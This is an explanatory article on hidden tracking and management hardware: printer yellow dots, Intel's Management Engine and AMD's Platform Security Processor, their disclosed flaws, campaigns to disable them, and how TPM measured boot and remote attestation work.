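On 22 November 2004 the magazine PC World revealed that several companies' colour laser printers and copiers printed a hidden code on every document. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes the article as saying that governments already used the code to track counterfeiters. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeit money, admitted making a deal with selected manufacturers, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. But the public did not know what the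 code contained.

EFF asked supporters to send in printouts. The yellow tracking dots on them are less than a millimetre wide and almost invisible on white paper, but they look black under blue light. The team photographed the dots through a $60 children's microscope and worked out the code used by Xerox's DocuColor printers in about a week. Seth Schoen, one of the researchers, said the work cost less than $1,000 (Cheung, *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*).

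EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of dots, 15 columns by 8 rows, that the printer repeats across the whole page. The top row and the left column are for checking errors, which leaves 14 columns of seven positions each. From top to bottom, the positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a column's value is the sum of its dots. The columns record the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number, which is stored two digits to a column.

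For example, a printer with the serial number 00654321 prints columns that encode 00, 65, 43 and 21. The column for 65 has dots at 64 and 1. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so the printer adds a third dot in the top row. If a reader misses one dot, its column and row will each have an even number of dots, which shows where the mistake is.

Since October 2005, anyone with a DocuColor page and a magnifying glass has been able to read the code. It does not name the person who printed the page, so an investigator also needs a record of who bought or used the machine. Other makers' codes were harder to decode. *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), a set of conference slides, reports that researchers had only partly decoded the dates and times from Epson and Konica Minolta machines and had not yet found the serial numbers.

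The yellow dots don't benefit the printer's owner, and manufacturers provided no way to turn them off. Owners who know about the dots can avoid them by using a black-and-white printer, or mask the code with extra dots using software that researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released in 2018.

EFF warned that a government could use printers' identifying dots to identify people who printed leaflets against it (*Advocates crack printer identifier code*, 2005). Its lawyer Lee Tien was even more troubled by the government's dealings with private companies. A later campaign, Seeing Yellow, attacked the dots as a threat to "free, anonymous speech", according to Dr. Dobb's. Neither effort ended the use of the dots.

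### Usefulness and exposure

People who run servers and networks routinely use PPIN, the IMEI and the MAC address, and would need a replacement if these identifiers disappeared. Hardly anyone depended on the Pentium III number, so Intel could drop it without breaking anything. Strangers could read MAC addresses and UDIDs, and companies built tracking businesses on them. Although these identifiers were useful, Apple and Google then restricted access to them in ways that kept most of the legitimate uses. Access to PPIN was restricted from the start, and it has not needed a similar change.

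The printer dots fit this pattern badly. They are useless to the owner, the makers kept them secret, and campaigners exposed and decoded them, yet they stayed. One likely reason is that the Secret Service wanted them and several manufacturers had agreed, so no single company was as obvious a target as Intel had been. Buyers also had no safe alternative, because the EFF researchers who tried to steer people towards printers without yellow dots could not promise that those printers didn't hide some other code.

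## Intel's Management Engine and AMD's Platform Security Processor

Nearly every Intel PC made since about 2008 contains a management processor called the Management Engine (ME). AMD has built an equivalent, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), into its processors since about 2013. Unlike a serial number, which does nothing until a program reads it, the ME and PSP run their own programs. Both start before the main processor and help start it. Critics call them backdoors, which Intel and AMD deny.

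### Inside the Management Engine

The Management Engine (ME) is in the chipset, the group of chips that connects the main processor to the drives, the USB ports and the network. Intel (2018) now calls it the Converged Security and Management Engine, a name that also covers the server version, but most people still call it the ME.

*Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security*, a 2022 Intel white paper by Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, describes the Management Engine (ME) as having a 32-bit processor based on the company's old 486 design. The ME also has an encryption unit and less than two megabytes of its own memory, which the main processor cannot read. Its operating system is based on Minix, a small system originally written for teaching. The firmware shares a flash chip with the BIOS and runs only if Intel has signed it. Owners get updates from the PC's manufacturer,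 not from Intel.

When someone plugs in and starts a recent Intel PC, events run roughly in this order:

1. The ME's processor runs code from read-only memory (ROM), which Intel cannot change after making the chip. The code reads the chip's secret keys from fuses and derives further keys from them.
2. The ROM code loads the next piece of firmware from the flash chip and checks Intel's signature.
3. That firmware loads a patch for the controller that manages the computer's power, without which the main processor cannot start. It then loads the ME's operating system.
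4. The main processor starts. If the PC maker has enabled a feature called Boot Guard, the computer checks that the BIOS is the maker's own before running it.
5. The BIOS sets up the main memory and tells the ME that it is ready. The ME uses a reserved area of it, 8 to 32 megabytes on one generation of chips, for code and data that do not fit in its own memory. It encrypts what it puts there.
6. The BIOS loads Windows or Linux. The ME loads its remaining programs and keeps running.

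Since the main processor depends on the ME to start, owners cannot simply remove it, which has complicated their efforts to switch it off.

Some of the ME's functions clearly benefit the owner. Boot Guard makes it harder for an intruder to replace the BIOS, and the ME can act as a TPM and store the keys that encrypt the owner's disk. Other functions mainly benefit someone else. For example, the ME protects the keys that streaming services use to stop people copying films. EFF objected that such a module works against the user and should never be present by default.

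The ME also holds a private key for proving to a remote server that it is genuine. From 2008 Intel used a scheme for this called Enhanced Privacy ID, in which many chips formed a group that shared one public key, but each chip had its own private key. A server could tell that a signature came from a chip in the group, but not which one. This avoided the main privacy problem with the Pentium III's serial number, which was that each chip reported the same number to everyone who asked. Intel's newer chips issue their own certificates instead.

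### Active Management Technology

Active Management Technology (AMT) is a remote-administration program that runs on the ME. Intel sells it to businesses as part of its vPro platform. Consumer PCs do not have it, and neither do servers, which usually have a baseboard management controller for the same purpose.

With AMT, a technician can see a distant PC's screen, use its keyboard and mouse, turn it on or off, and start it from a disk image stored elsewhere. Unlike ordinary remote-desktop software, AMT does not depend on Windows, so it works even when Windows will not start. It also works while the PC is off, if the machine has power and a network connection.

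An administrator must set up AMT before it will respond over the network. EFF noted in 2017 that PCs commonly arrived with AMT enabled but not yet set up, and that Apple's Macs had an ME but no AMT. Turning off AMT does not turn off the ME, although press reports often treat the two as the same.

### AMD's version

The PSP, which AMD now calls the AMD Secure Processor, is a small ARM processor inside AMD's main processor chip. Like the ME, it starts with code in ROM and loads signed firmware from the flash chip that also holds the BIOS. According to TechPowerUp, the PSP handles basic memory initialisation and many security functions on the Ryzen processors AMD introduced in 2017. The main processor's cores start afterwards.

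The PSP can also act as a TPM. On AMD's EPYC server chips, it manages the keys for Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which encrypts the memory of each cloud customer's virtual machine so that the company running the server cannot easily read it.

AMD's business PCs support remote administration through DASH, an industry standard that usually runs in the network card on wired machines. AMD did not build a direct counterpart to AMT around the PSP, so the PSP's critics have worried more about its access to memory than its access to the network.

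### The 2017 login flaw

On 1 May 2017 Intel disclosed a flaw in AMT, CVE-2017-5689, which Maksim Malyutin of the security company Embedi had found. AMT required anyone logging in to send a response that could be calculated only with the password, but it did not check the response properly. *Intel Active Management Technology, Intel Small Business Technology and Intel Standard Manageability* (Qualys, 2017) explains that a person without the password could log in as the administrator.

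Intel (2017) rated the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 when exploited over a network. It affected business machines with AMT or a related Intel product, but not consumer PCs with consumer firmware. CERT-EU's *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service* lists every such Intel platform from 2008 to 2017 as affected. Qualys found thousands of systems with remote management visible on the open internet.

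A network attack worked only if someone had already set up AMT. On some Windows PCs, a user without administrator rights could set it up and then take over the machine. An intruder could use the computer as if sitting in front of it, or install another operating system. EFF pointed out that this gave an intruder less power than controlling the ME itself, because AMT gave no direct access to the computer's memory.

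The fix was new firmware, which each PC maker had to prepare for its own models. Intel also published a workaround for owners who could not get the update. GCVE's *CVE-2017-5689* (2017) records that in January 2022 the flaw was on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

### Running code inside the ME

Running code inside the ME would give an intruder the ME's own powers, rather than only the technician's powers that come from breaking into AMT. In 2009, Alexander Tereshkin and Rafal Wojtczuk became the first to show publicly that this was possible, by inserting code into the area of main memory reserved for the ME. Intel responded by encrypting that area.

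For some years, few researchers studied Intel's Management Engine (ME). In its 2017 paper *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, the security company Positive Technologies counted only three publicly known flaws in the ME and Active Management Technology (AMT) until then, partly because the firmware was hard to study. Early versions ran on a processor with an unfamiliar instruction set. Version 11, which Intel introduced in 2015, ran on an ordinary Intel design that researchers already had tools for, but it used a form of compression that outsiders could not unpack. Once Positive Technologies had worked out the compression, it could read the programs.

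Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, researchers at Positive Technologies, reported a serious flaw to Intel in June 2017. One of the Management Engine's start-up programs copied an unsigned settings file into memory without checking that it fit. An oversized file could overwrite adjacent data and let an attacker take control. Intel then reviewed its firmware and on 20 November published advisory SA-00086, which listed eight flaws.

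The most serious flaws affected the sixth to eighth generations of Intel's Core processors and related server and low-power chips. Intel (2017) warned that a successful attacker could run code "outside the visibility of the user and operating system" and impersonate the ME when the computer's security was being verified. Seven of the eight flaws required local or physical access, and the other required an AMT administrator's login. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* argued that a remote attack was also possible, but only if AMT was active, the attacker could log in to it, and the BIOS was poorly protected.

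Intel released fixes, except for the oldest versions of the firmware, which it no longer supported. Positive Technologies (2017) warned that the updates did not fully solve the problem, because anyone able to write to the ME's part of the flash chip could put the old firmware back. Later chipsets can record the minimum acceptable version in fuses and refuse anything older. This blocks the attack if the PC maker enables it, but the owner can then never return to an earlier version.

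### A mistake in the ROM

The ME has a unit that controls which other components may reach its memory. On many chips, this unit was off after every reset until the ROM code turned it on. Until then, for several hundred microseconds, another component in the chipset could read or change the ME's memory.

Intel first disclosed the flaw, CVE-2019-0090, along with many others in May 2019 and released firmware patches (Intel, 2019). In March 2020, Positive Technologies reported that the flaw was in the ROM, which could not be patched. According to TechTarget, Positive Technologies called it "unfixable" and said it affected most Intel chipsets from the previous five years.

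Intel (2020) replied with an unusually detailed white paper. Intel said that the researchers had used a machine whose manufacturer had not completed the final security steps, and that updated firmware blocked the known attacks. Newer chips, beginning with the Ice Lake generation, turned the protection on at reset. But Intel acknowledged that a successful attacker could obtain the computer's attestation keys and load different firmware into the ME. Several older chipsets could not refuse old firmware, so someone with physical access could still undo the patches. Positive Technologies was therefore right that the mistake would last as long as the chips did, although few attackers could have used it.

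Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed*, which appeared no earlier than March 2024, reports that researchers extracted the key that decrypts the secret keys stored in the fuses of two families of low-power chips, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. Each chip has its own secret keys, but all chips of the same generation share the key that decrypts them. On Apollo Lake, the researchers could also get the encrypted contents of the fuses by disturbing the chip's voltage. Anyone with both has the secrets underlying everything the ME protects on that machine. Updates don't help, because the ME derives its new keys from the same fuses.

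Those chips are no longer made, but many are still in use in industrial and other equipment. Positive Technologies said newer systems had the same weakness in how they stored the shared key. The weakness would become critical in those systems if someone found a new way to run code inside the ME.

Intel said in *IPAS* (2020), a security bulletin, that its own staff had found 87 per cent of the ME flaws it dealt with in 2019. This is reassuring about Intel's diligence, but it also suggests that the three flaws publicly known in 2017 were a poor guide to the total.

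### The AMD flaws of 2018

In March 2018 CTS Labs, a small Israeli security company, announced 13 flaws in AMD products, most of them in the PSP. SecurityWeek reported that the company gave AMD one day's notice, whereas researchers commonly allow about three months. CTS Labs published no technical details, arguing that early publicity put pressure on the manufacturer while withholding the details protected customers. Many security specialists suspected exaggeration at first, but an outside firm, Trail of Bits, had already confirmed that the flaws were real.

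The flaws that CTS Labs named MASTERKEY let an attacker who could install a malicious BIOS put persistent malware into the PSP. This malware could defeat the PSP's TPM and the encryption of virtual machines. In its report, quoted by CDRinfo, the company warned that an intruder could gain full access to a compromised system, including its physical memory. AMD replied a week later that all the flaws required administrator access, which already lets an attacker do a great deal of damage, and promised firmware updates within weeks. That was a fair objection to the more alarming headlines, but the flaws were not harmless, since malware in the PSP, like other firmware malware, would survive a clean reinstallation of the operating system.

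A more recent flaw came from reference code that manufacturers build into their products. The industry group that writes the TPM standard publishes this code, and in 2025 the group reported a mistake that could let an ordinary program read data stored in a TPM or disrupt its operation. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* states that the company believes the TPMs in its firmware are affected.

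### Are they backdoors?

People who call these processors backdoors can mean that the processors have the access a backdoor would need, that they contain flaws an intruder can exploit, or that someone deliberately built hidden access into them. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

The ME comes close to having the necessary access on any PC, and certainly has it on one with AMT. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* says the ME has "virtually unlimited access" to the data on a computer and can alter network traffic and the picture on the screen. After breaking in, the researchers found about 50 devices inside the chipset that only the ME could fully control. Intel says the ME has a limited number of connections to the rest of the machine. Its 2020 white paper adds that a feature called VT-d, if properly configured, keeps even a compromised ME out of the main memory. But the operating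 system or BIOS has to configure VT-d, and the same white paper lists an unauthorised BIOS among the possible results of a compromised ME, so an intruder could tamper with the software that sets up the protection.

Network access varies more. On a business PC with AMT, remote control beneath the operating system is an advertised feature. On a home PC without AMT, an attacker would find it much harder to reach the ME from outside, and *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* lists the network as an attack route only for vPro machines. TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor* also argued that an intruder would probably learn little from a PC that was switched off, with its disk still and its memory empty, but noted that AMT could turn the PC on. AMD's PSP sets up the memory and handles the keys, so it too is in a good position to spy on the PC's owner, though it would need another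 component to send anything out.

Both processors have had exploitable flaws, and attackers have used at least the one in Intel's AMT. Whether a flaw was a mistake hardly matters to an owner whose computer an intruder already controls, but it affects what the owner should do next. A manufacturer can be trusted to repair its own mistakes, at least while it supports the product. An owner who suspects the flaw was deliberate has no reason to install that manufacturer's updates.

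No public evidence shows that anyone built hidden access into either processor, although the accusation is common and a Chinese industry association made it against Intel in 2024. TechRepublic concluded that the ME was "of course" a backdoor, but only under a broad definition that includes documented remote access, and its writer did not believe that Intel had acted maliciously. Steve Grobman, an Intel chief technology officer, said that the company "does not put back doors in its products" and that its products give it no access without the user's explicit permission. AMD has called backdoor allegations "unfounded", according to TweakTown's *AMD responds to hardware backdoor allegations*, though it was speaking of its processors in general.

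A guilty company would make the same denials, and both companies keep their source code secret. AMD declined to publish the PSP's code. HotHardware's *AMD Confirms It Won't Opensource EPYC's Platform Security Processor Code* reports that AMD executives pointed instead to outside security teams the company had hired to attack the PSP, and to tests by some PC makers.

Better evidence comes from Positive Technologies, which had no reason to protect Intel. Its researchers unpacked the ME's programs and, after gaining access, could read the memory of every process. They reported several embarrassing flaws but no deliberate backdoor, and later praised the architecture as the work of "top-notch professionals". Their findings make a crude backdoor unlikely in the versions they studied, but can't rule out a subtle one, since a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a careless mistake.

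The same researchers' strongest accusation concerns a debugging module for Intel's engineers. The ROM code normally locks the chip's secret keys before any other firmware runs, but according to *Last barrier destroyed*, it leaves the keys accessible when this module is present. Intel's engineers could then extract the keys from any machine they had physical access to, and possibly remotely, and decrypt data that depends on the ME's built-in TPM. The researchers call this "a real backdoor", but they had never seen the module, which is not in the firmware that Intel gives PC makers.

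Intel did not hide the module's existence either. Hasarfaty and Moyal (2019) mentioned it in their security conference slides, *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine*, and also wrote that the signing key for debugging is disabled on finished chips. The module is better described as a powerful service tool than as proof of secret access. There is more reason to worry about what Intel could do, or what a government could order it to do. Intel holds the keys that sign the ME's firmware, so it could give a future version access that today's does not have, and the owner would have no practical way to tell.

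## Campaigns to disable the Management Engine and its AMD counterpart

Some owners would not rely on Intel's assurances about the Management Engine (ME) and tried to turn it off. They could delete most of its firmware, set a hidden bit that stops it early, or buy a computer without the ME. Campaigners also asked Intel for an official off switch and AMD for the source code of its Platform Security Processor (PSP), but neither company agreed.

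### Deleting the firmware

On Intel PCs from before about 2009, an owner could erase the ME's firmware completely. Starting with the Nehalem generation of processors, a PC without valid ME firmware turned itself off after 30 minutes. Corna, in *me_cleaner*, guesses that Intel added the shutdown to stop thieves from erasing the ME to escape Anti-Theft, a service that could track and wipe stolen laptops. Intel removed Anti-Theft in 2014, according to *Intel ME myths and reality*, a talk at the 34C3 conference by Nicola Corna and the researcher Igor Skochinsky. Even so, newer PCs will not start at all without ME firmware, according to the documentation of Dasharo, a line of open-source firmware from the company 3mdeb.

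Owners cannot replace the firmware with their own either, because the ME runs only code that Intel has signed. But Intel signs each section of the firmware separately, and the table that lists the sections has only a checksum, which anyone can recalculate after editing the table. Trammell Hudson discovered that an owner could therefore delete most of the firmware without invalidating the signatures on the rest. In November 2016 Corna started me_cleaner, a program that automates the deletion.

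After me_cleaner strips the firmware, the ME starts, sets up the hardware, fails to find the rest of its programs and stops. On chips from Nehalem until about 2015, me_cleaner reduces the firmware from 1.5 megabytes, or 5 megabytes with Active Management Technology (AMT), to about 90 kilobytes. On Skylake and later chips, it has to leave about 300 kilobytes because the computer needs four of the ME's modules to start.

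The owner has to open the computer and connect a programming device to use the tool, because the operating system usually cannot write to the ME's part of the flash chip. EFF warned that the tool could leave a machine permanently unable to start, and Dasharo's developers advise against using it in products without extensive testing because it sometimes disrupts power management. The open-source BIOS project coreboot still adopted the tool as an option for people building their own firmware, as its *ME Cleaner* guide shows.

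### The High Assurance Platform bit

In August 2017 three researchers at Positive Technologies announced a neater way to stop the ME. Intel supplies PC makers with software for configuring it, and copies circulate online. The researchers found a setting in the software's files called "reserve_hap", with a comment explaining that HAP stood for High Assurance Platform. Through a web search, they linked the name to an NSA trusted-computing programme. When they turned the setting on, Intel's status tool showed "Alt Disable Mode" and the ME stopped responding to commands.

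Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* explains that when the bit is set, the ME still starts the main processor as usual but then enters an endless loop instead of launching its other programs. It leaves the loop only when the computer restarts or shuts down, and the researchers found no code that could bring it back sooner. According to Corna's *HAP AltMeDisable bit* (2018), Skochinsky found a bit with the same effect in older versions of the ME.

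The bit protects an owner from flaws in the programs it keeps from starting, but the start-up code still runs. The serious flaw that Positive Technologies had reported to Intel that June was in that code, so setting the bit did not prevent attackers from exploiting it. In *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a message to the coreboot mailing list, Pearson (2017) objected that the ME was "limited but NOT disabled". This description is more accurate, and it also applies to me_cleaner.

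Intel told the researchers that it had made the change at the request of PC makers, whose customer was evaluating the US government's High Assurance Platform programme. It had done only limited testing of the mode and did not officially support it. Dasharo comments in its documentation that "Not even the US government trusts ME entirely!" The news still annoyed critics. EFF had complained in May that there was no way to disable the ME, but Intel had already built one for a government programme without telling other buyers, such as newspapers or hospitals, that might reasonably have wanted the same precaution.

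The bit is poor evidence that the ME was a government backdoor, though some people took it as a sign of one. Corna and Skochinsky's slides quote an online commenter who asked why a government that controlled Intel would need to request such a switch. But an intelligence agency might want to disable a backdoor on its own computers while using it on other people's. A simpler explanation is that a cautious customer wanted less unnecessary software on sensitive machines. Positive Technologies also thought the bit met a typical government requirement to reduce leaks.

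### Demands and boycotts

EFF had published its demands a week after Intel disclosed the AMT login flaw. It asked Intel to:

- document the modules installed on each version of the ME;
- give customers a way to check the code for vulnerabilities;
- offer a supported way to disable the ME or, if that was impossible, minimal firmware that outsiders could audit;
- provide similarly small firmware for owners who wanted a particular security function, such as Boot Guard, and nothing else.

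EFF accepted that some people found some of the ME's functions useful, but argued that the owner should decide whether to install them. It said that Intel processors might be unsuitable for many kinds of critical infrastructure until Intel acted. The demands were fairly modest, since Intel could have met them and still sold AMT to every company that wanted it.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users can study and change, took a harder line. Its essay *The Intel Management Engine* called the ME an attack on users' freedom and told people who wanted an Intel computer to choose an old one without an ME, or one with the ME disabled. It also noted that AMD computers made after 2013 had similar problems, so switching to AMD would not avoid them.

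People who avoided both companies' recent processors had to accept slow or unusual hardware. A developer of the Linux distribution Debian wrote on Slashdot in 2017 that they were still using a desktop with an AMD chip from before the PSP and planned to buy an ARM laptop. They described the desktop as adequate but starting to seem old.

Google had more power to act because it designs many of its own servers. HEXUS reported in December 2017 that Google was investigating how to disable the ME in them. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Computer Vendor System76 To Disable Intel ME Firmware* listed Google among the organisations disabling it.

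### What sellers meant by "disabled"

Purism, a small US company that sells laptops to people concerned about privacy, used both methods. Its developer Youness Alaoui first tried me_cleaner on the company's Skylake laptops, but the Wi-Fi then worked only some of the time. The ME controls the clock signal that the Wi-Fi card needs, and me_cleaner had deleted the settings for it. When Positive Technologies published the bit, Alaoui found that the laptops' firmware was too old to have it. A newer version with the old settings worked. Purism calculated that 14.42 per cent of the ME's code remained, 360 kilobytes out of 2.5 megabytes.

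In a press release of 19 October 2017, Purism (2017) described the ME as "completely and verifiably disabled" on its Librem 13 and 15 laptops. "Completely" was an exaggeration, since the remaining code still ran every time the laptop started, and Purism said in the same release that its next step was to remove the ME entirely. But it shipped the laptops with the ME stopped by default and offered the change to recent customers as an update. Purism also avoided Intel network cards and processors with AMT, which made remote access through the ME much less likely.

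System76, a US seller of Linux computers, announced its own plan in November 2017. According to Neowin's *Linux hardware vendor outlines Intel Management Engine firmware plan*, the company would disable the ME on laptops with sixth- to eighth-generation Intel processors. It said disabling it would not affect how the laptops worked. On desktops, it would leave the ME on and install Intel's fixes.

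Disabling the ME was harder on later laptops. These can sleep in S3, which cuts power to almost everything except the memory, or in the newer S0ix, which keeps the processor in a very low-power state. A bug in System76's firmware broke S3, so the company switched to S0ix, which needed the ME. System76 (2023) announced that it had fixed the bug and disabled the ME again on most models, but not on some with 11th-generation chips, where S3 did not work. The company now promises to disable the ME only where this does not break functions such as sleep (System76, *What is the Intel Management Engine?*).

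Dell was the only large manufacturer in the group. In December 2017 PC Perspective (2017) reported that three of its business machines came with an option called "ME Inoperable" for about $20. HEXUS listed several more models, with the option priced from $17 to $30. Dell replied that it had provided the option for years to commercial customers who asked for it and had put it on its public website by mistake. It added that the option could disable other functions too and advised interested customers to speak to a sales representative.

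Dell's version was also weaker than Purism's. Dasharo's documentation gives it as an example of soft-disabling, in which the BIOS sends the ME a command to stop. The full firmware stays in place, and the ME remains stopped only until it receives a command to restart, so an intruder who controlled the BIOS could presumably reverse the setting.

### The request to AMD

AMD's critics had hoped the company would publish the PSP's source code as well as let users disable it. In March 2017, during a Reddit Q&A about AMD's new Ryzen processors, a user asked the company to release the code, arguing that this would improve security and give AMD an advantage over Intel. AMD had no such plans but said that the request had "CEO level attention", as quoted in futuristicrabbit's Slashdot post *Message For AMD*. Edward Snowden, who had exposed the NSA's mass surveillance, also supported the request.

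The developers of Libreboot, a version of coreboot without closed code, asked for the signing keys as well as the source code. Without the keys, owners could have inspected the code but not installed their own version. But publishing the key that signs every PSP's firmware would also have let attackers sign malicious firmware, so a safe scheme would have needed a separate key for each owner. In *call on AMD to release src+specs+datasheets for ryzen*, Taiidan (2017) was delighted by AMD's answer but thought the PSP should have been an optional module that owners could remove.

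In July, AMD refused to release the source code for its Platform Security Processor (PSP). "We have no plans on releasing it to the public," AMD executives said in a video discussion quoted in Slashdot's *AMD Has No Plans To Release PSP Code*. TechPowerUp's *AMD Confirms its Platform Security Processor Code will Remain Closed-Source* (2017) suggested that AMD might have licensed some of the code from others or might not want to help Intel.

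Late in 2017 some owners of AMD motherboards found a BIOS option that appeared to turn the PSP off. Its description, quoted in the Purism forum discussion *Is this a good news?*, mentioned only "BIOS PSP driver execution". The option stopped the BIOS from communicating with the PSP, which disabled functions such as the built-in TPM, but the PSP still started first and kept running. In 2024 an ASRock motherboard owner reported that the option had disappeared after a BIOS update.

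In 2023, AMD released the source code of the PSP firmware that manages encrypted virtual machines, but readers discussing *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open Source* pointed out that owners could not compile and run it themselves.

That year AMD also introduced openSIL, an open-source replacement for AGESA, the closed code that initializes its main processors at start-up. *AMD Confirms openSIL Support For Zen 6 Ryzen “Medusa” CPUs* (Mujtaba, October 2025) reported that AMD planned to support openSIL on its "Venice" server chips in 2026 and on "Medusa" PC chips in the first half of 2027. AMD (2026) announced in May that it was increasing Venice production.

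On 30 July 2026, 3mdeb released Dasharo 0.9.0 for a current MSI desktop motherboard. Klotz (2026), in *First open-source firmware for AM5 officially launches*, describes it as the first open-source firmware for AMD's AM5 desktop platform. The release works only with Ryzen 8000G processors. The more common Ryzen 7000 and 9000 chips will not start with it because AMD has not published the openSIL code they need, according to *Dasharo 0.9.0* (2026). 3DM's *首款AMD锐龙 AM5开源固件发布* (2026) reported that 3mdeb calculated its firmware contained 79.1 per cent less closed code than MSI's.

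The PSP's firmware is among the code that remains closed. A participant in *AMD says it will move to open source firmware by 2026*, another discussion on Purism's forum, compared openSIL to a magician's trick that draws attention away from the PSP. The comparison is unfair because openSIL lets outsiders inspect important code for the first time, but openSIL does not meet the 2017 request. ServerNews' *Ядра RISC-V пропишутся в чипах AMD Zen 6* (2026) reported in November that Linux source code points to a PSP in the next generation too, running on RISC-V cores instead of ARM ones. RISC-V is an open processor design, but firmware written for it can still be closed.

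### Why the processors stayed

The number of computers with a disabled ME is unknown but must be small compared with the number Intel has sold. Purism and System76 are small sellers, and Dell offered its option only to selected customers. By 2025 about 4,660 people had bookmarked me_cleaner on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is many for such a specialised tool but few compared with the size of the PC market. SecurityWeek reported that Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, HPE, Lenovo and Panasonic responded to the 2017 flaws by preparing Intel's fixes for their customers.

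Intel later published detailed white papers on the ME's security, which partly answered EFF's request for documentation. But it kept the source code secret and gave ordinary buyers no supported way to turn the ME off. It also made old firmware harder to reinstall, which helps protect against attackers but gives owners no more choice. Disabling the ME is also harder on recent laptops. Users in *Disabling intel ME*, a discussion on the forum of the security-focused operating system Qubes, report that the High Assurance Platform bit breaks S0ix sleep and that the firmware on newer ThinkPads is hard to modify.

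Intel gave up the Pentium III serial number within about 15 months, but almost nobody had used it. By 2017 a PC needed the ME to start, and Intel had added so many functions to it that removing it would have meant redesigning the computer. In their slides, Corna and Skochinsky list fan control, the built-in TPM and workarounds for chip faults, and argue that many such functions benefit from a separate processor. Businesses also paid for AMT. Tom's Hardware's *Intel AMT Vulnerability Shows Intel’s Management Engine Can Be Dangerous* suggested that Intel might not want to give up copy protection either.

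These are good reasons for keeping the ME, but they do not explain why Intel refused to support a switch that would stop it after start-up. The High Assurance Platform bit already did this. Supporting it for everyone would have cost money, as System76's trouble with sleep mode suggests, and few buyers knew enough to ask. The most influential buyers could also make private arrangements. Because a government programme had the bit and some of Dell's corporate customers had a factory option, they had little reason to join a campaign for a public switch.

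## Trusted computing and the first dispute over attestation

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) came from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, the industry group that Intel mentioned when it gave up the Pentium III serial number. Between 2002 and 2004, critics warned that companies would use attestation, the TPM's signed reports of a computer's start-up software, to dictate what people ran on their own PCs. They aimed most of their criticism at Palladium, a Microsoft project that would have built attestation into Windows.

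### How a TPM records start-up

A TPM keeps its record in registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of them. It can only send the TPM a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register by a fixed rule:

new value = hash(old value joined to measurement)

*TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) describes start-up as a chain in which each component measures the next before handing over control. The chain begins with a small piece of firmware that everyone has to trust, because it measures itself. Each measurement is a hash of a component, such as the operating system's kernel. A hash function turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length, and even a slight change to the input gives a completely different number. According to Microsoft's *TPM Replay*, a PC's TPM has at least 24 registers, of which the first eight cover the firmware and the next eight the operating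 system.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a two-digit register, three-digit measurements, and a hash that is the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00 and the firmware's measurement is 512. Joined, they make 00512, which leaves a remainder of 27. The table continues the calculation for a normal start and for one in which somebody has altered the boot loader, the program that loads the kernel.

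| Component | Normal start | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 00 joined to 512 gives 27 | 00 joined to 512 gives 27 |
| Boot loader | 27 joined to 274 gives 17 | 27 joined to 641 gives 93 |
| Kernel | 17 joined to 836 gives **85** | 93 joined to 836 gives **37** |

The kernel is the same both times, but the final value differs because the register carries the earlier change forward. The altered boot loader cannot hide the change, since the firmware measured it before it ran and the TPM has no command to restore the previous value. It could easily find an extra measurement that brought the register back to 85 with this toy hash, but that is infeasible with a real one. The order of measurements also matters, as 3mdeb (2020) points out in a guide to checking these values. If the kernel were measured before the boot loader, the register would end at 87.

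The TPM does not stop the altered boot loader from running, and the final value does not show whether a virus, an update or the owner changed the loader. But the TPM can tie a secret to a register value, which engineers call sealing. If the owner seals a disk's encryption key to the value 85, the TPM will not release the key when the register holds 37.

### From a record to a refusal

Remote attestation sends the record to somebody else. Combining the accounts in *TPMSpy* and *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, the exchange goes roughly like this:

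1. A service sends the computer a random number, so that the computer cannot reuse an old report.
2. The TPM signs the random number and its register values with a private key that stays in the chip.
3. The computer sends the signed values, along with a log of every measurement. The operating system keeps this log because the TPM has too little memory for it.
4. The service checks the signature, compares the logged measurements with those of software it knows, and repeats the calculation to see whether the log produces the signed values.

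Some AI accelerators now produce similar reports.

Attestation works only if computers measure the same things in the same way each time. Lacko and Švenda recorded the TPM traffic of Linux systems running 2020 to 2025 versions of systemd, the program that starts most of their services. They found inconsistent measurements that prevented reliable attestation on some systems with encrypted disks, so a computer that nobody has tampered with can fail the check.

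A service that can recognise approved software can also refuse all other software. In *Trusted Computing*, a report for EFF, Schoen (2003) recalled that Microsoft's MSN site had briefly refused to serve browsers made by other companies. Users of those browsers got in by having the browser identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would prevent this workaround, because the evidence would come from the TPM instead of the browser. A site's owner might block other software for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting visitors to use a program that shows the site's advertisements.

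Schneier had dismissed the Pentium III serial number because a PC could report a false one. A TPM largely fixes that weakness, so it is far more useful for security than the serial number was, but it also gives services far more power over the computer's owner.

### Palladium and its critics

Microsoft (2002) described Palladium publicly in July 2002 and renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in January 2003, though most people kept using the old name. The system required a TPM-like chip and changes to the processor, chipset, graphics and USB hardware. A small protected kernel called the nexus would run beside Windows. Programs that used the nexus would get memory that even Windows could not read, a protected path to the keyboard and screen, sealed storage and attestation. Microsoft planned to include the system in Longhorn, the Windows version that became Vista.

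Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, published his objections to trusted computing in *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2002) and revised them in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003). He argued that it protected software companies and film studios from the PC's owner, and he expected software companies to gain most by making it harder for customers to leave.

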